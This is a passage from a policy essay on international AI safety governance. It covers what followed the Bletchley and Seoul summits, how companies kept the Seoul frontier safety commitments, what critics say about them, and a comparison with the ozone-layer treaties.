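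The summit still made the report international, which Britain could not have done alone. China or Brazil could easily have ignored a report commissioned only by Britain. This one became international because other governments nominated experts, and the writers had an interim version ready for the Seoul summit six months later. The meeting probably contributed more to this than the wording of the declaration, since Sunak needed the other governments to attend but could have done without a paragraph about catastrophic harm.

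The spread of AI safety institutes is better evidence that Bletchley led governments to create them. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had all set one up by the end of 2024. Leaders meeting in Seoul that May backed links between the institutes, and the institutes' network first met in San Francisco in November. All ten founding members, nine countries and the EU, had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. But 19 other countries had also endorsed it and were not among the founders, so endorsement alone was not enough. The governments that did create institutes may have been copying Britain and the United States rather than responding to Bletchley. Budget requests or cabinet papers that cited Bletchley would help settle the question.

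The institutes have lasted better than the language of the declaration. In 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both dropped "safety" from their names but kept working, the American one through a change of president. Closing an office with staff, equipment and agreements with companies takes more effort than dropping a phrase from the next declaration.

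### How companies kept their Seoul promises

The Seoul summit produced texts for both governments and companies. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AI developers promised to assess their models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this. In the most demanding clause, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and four more joined later.

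The signatories had until 10 February 2025 to produce the frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original 16 had missed at least part of the commitment by then. It gave six of them an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. By December, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do.

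The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. An earlier list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also named Mistral of France, Inflection AI of the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi among the missing companies. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as meeting the promise. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu, still had no published framework.

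Sixty percent of the signatories published a framework, which was the simplest thing they had promised, and some would have done it anyway. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The other nine frameworks came after the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, on or just before the deadline. That timing is hard to explain without the promise. This is probably the clearest case of a non-binding AI safety text changing what companies did, although this promise only required them to publish a document.

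In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are not surprising. But a company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more without devising new practices.

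Seoul's effect on shared terms is similarly mixed. METR found capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions, in nine of the 12 frameworks. Officials helped to spread such ideas. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a paper by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson on the British institute's website, summarised current thinking on how to write a framework. But companies, much like diplomats, evidently use vague wording to avoid difficult points. They often define their thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and give no way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and found "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as important as pausing development.

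Companies have retreated furthest from the promise to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. This may not strictly break the Seoul commitments, because companies were free to choose their thresholds, but stopping was the part of the promise most likely to cost them money. Some of the four now make their pledges depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one, but only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. One company's voluntary promise cannot meet that condition, so their position supports the case for an agreement between governments.

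The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026), so it is not a neutral judge. It also relies on what companies disclose. Its index lists Anthropic and Meta as having largely carried out their frameworks, but nobody outside the companies has verified this. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, to which customers can add their own safeguards. That is a reasonable complaint about the grades, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework, since Meta published one while releasing open models.

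Public criticism seems to have had some influence, although critics have less to expose when a company stays silent. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey in 2026. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said few had been willing to take part at the start. But xAI, which had answered before, did not answer in 2026. Only three of the six companies in the index from G7 countries had filed a report under the G7's voluntary scheme, whose reports the OECD publishes online.

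### The sceptics and the ozone layer

In November 2026 AI100, a Stanford University project, published its first general report in five years on AI and society. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the report found that the international talks since Bletchley had brought no progress on AI safety. It said the declarations had neither legal force nor any effect on norms, attention had moved from safety to economic benefits, and the United States and China both treated AI as a race they had to win.

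Sceptics can point out that the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without producing a binding rule, and that G7 leaders have made promises about AI since 2018. Weak statements may even do harm if companies and governments get credit for signing them and the pressure for binding rules fades. Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project warned about companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they do not keep.

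The Seoul commitments helped make safety frameworks common before the law required them, which made it harder for companies to call a legal requirement impractical. Publishing a framework was rare in 2023 and normal among leading Western developers by 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Signatories to the code of practice for the EU's AI Act must supply one to European officials. These laws would probably exist without the summit. California legislators had introduced an earlier bill requiring safety protocols in February 2024, and EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on the day the summit opened. Under the California law, as under the commitments, a company with a vague framework has little to violate.

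Defenders of weak texts often cite the protection of the ozone layer. In Vienna in March 1985, governments could not agree to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They instead adopted a treaty in which they promised to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures", but which did not limit any chemical. Two and a half years later, in Montreal, they agreed to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century, and amendments soon required a phase-out. Every UN member has since joined both agreements.

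The Vienna text helped bring about limits on CFCs, but so did other factors. Two months after the meeting, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. The United States, the largest producer, wanted limits, whereas it now opposes binding rules on AI. Governments could also count tonnes of CFCs and restrict trade with countries that stayed out. It is much harder to measure how dangerous an AI model is, or to stop it from crossing a border.

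The ozone example also comes from a list of successes. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments could not agree on a forest treaty and adopted a non-binding statement of principles instead. More than three decades later, there is still no global forest treaty. A fair test would take all the weak texts from a given period and count how many led to binding rules.

The Vienna talks had a permanent body to follow up on them, and governments could create one for the AI summits. Along with the convention, the delegates in Vienna asked the UN's environment programme to reopen talks on limits, aiming for a protocol by 1987. The programme had permanent staff who could call the meetings and keep the subject on governments' agendas. The Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds also had a date, but there was no permanent secretariat to pursue it when France took over as host.
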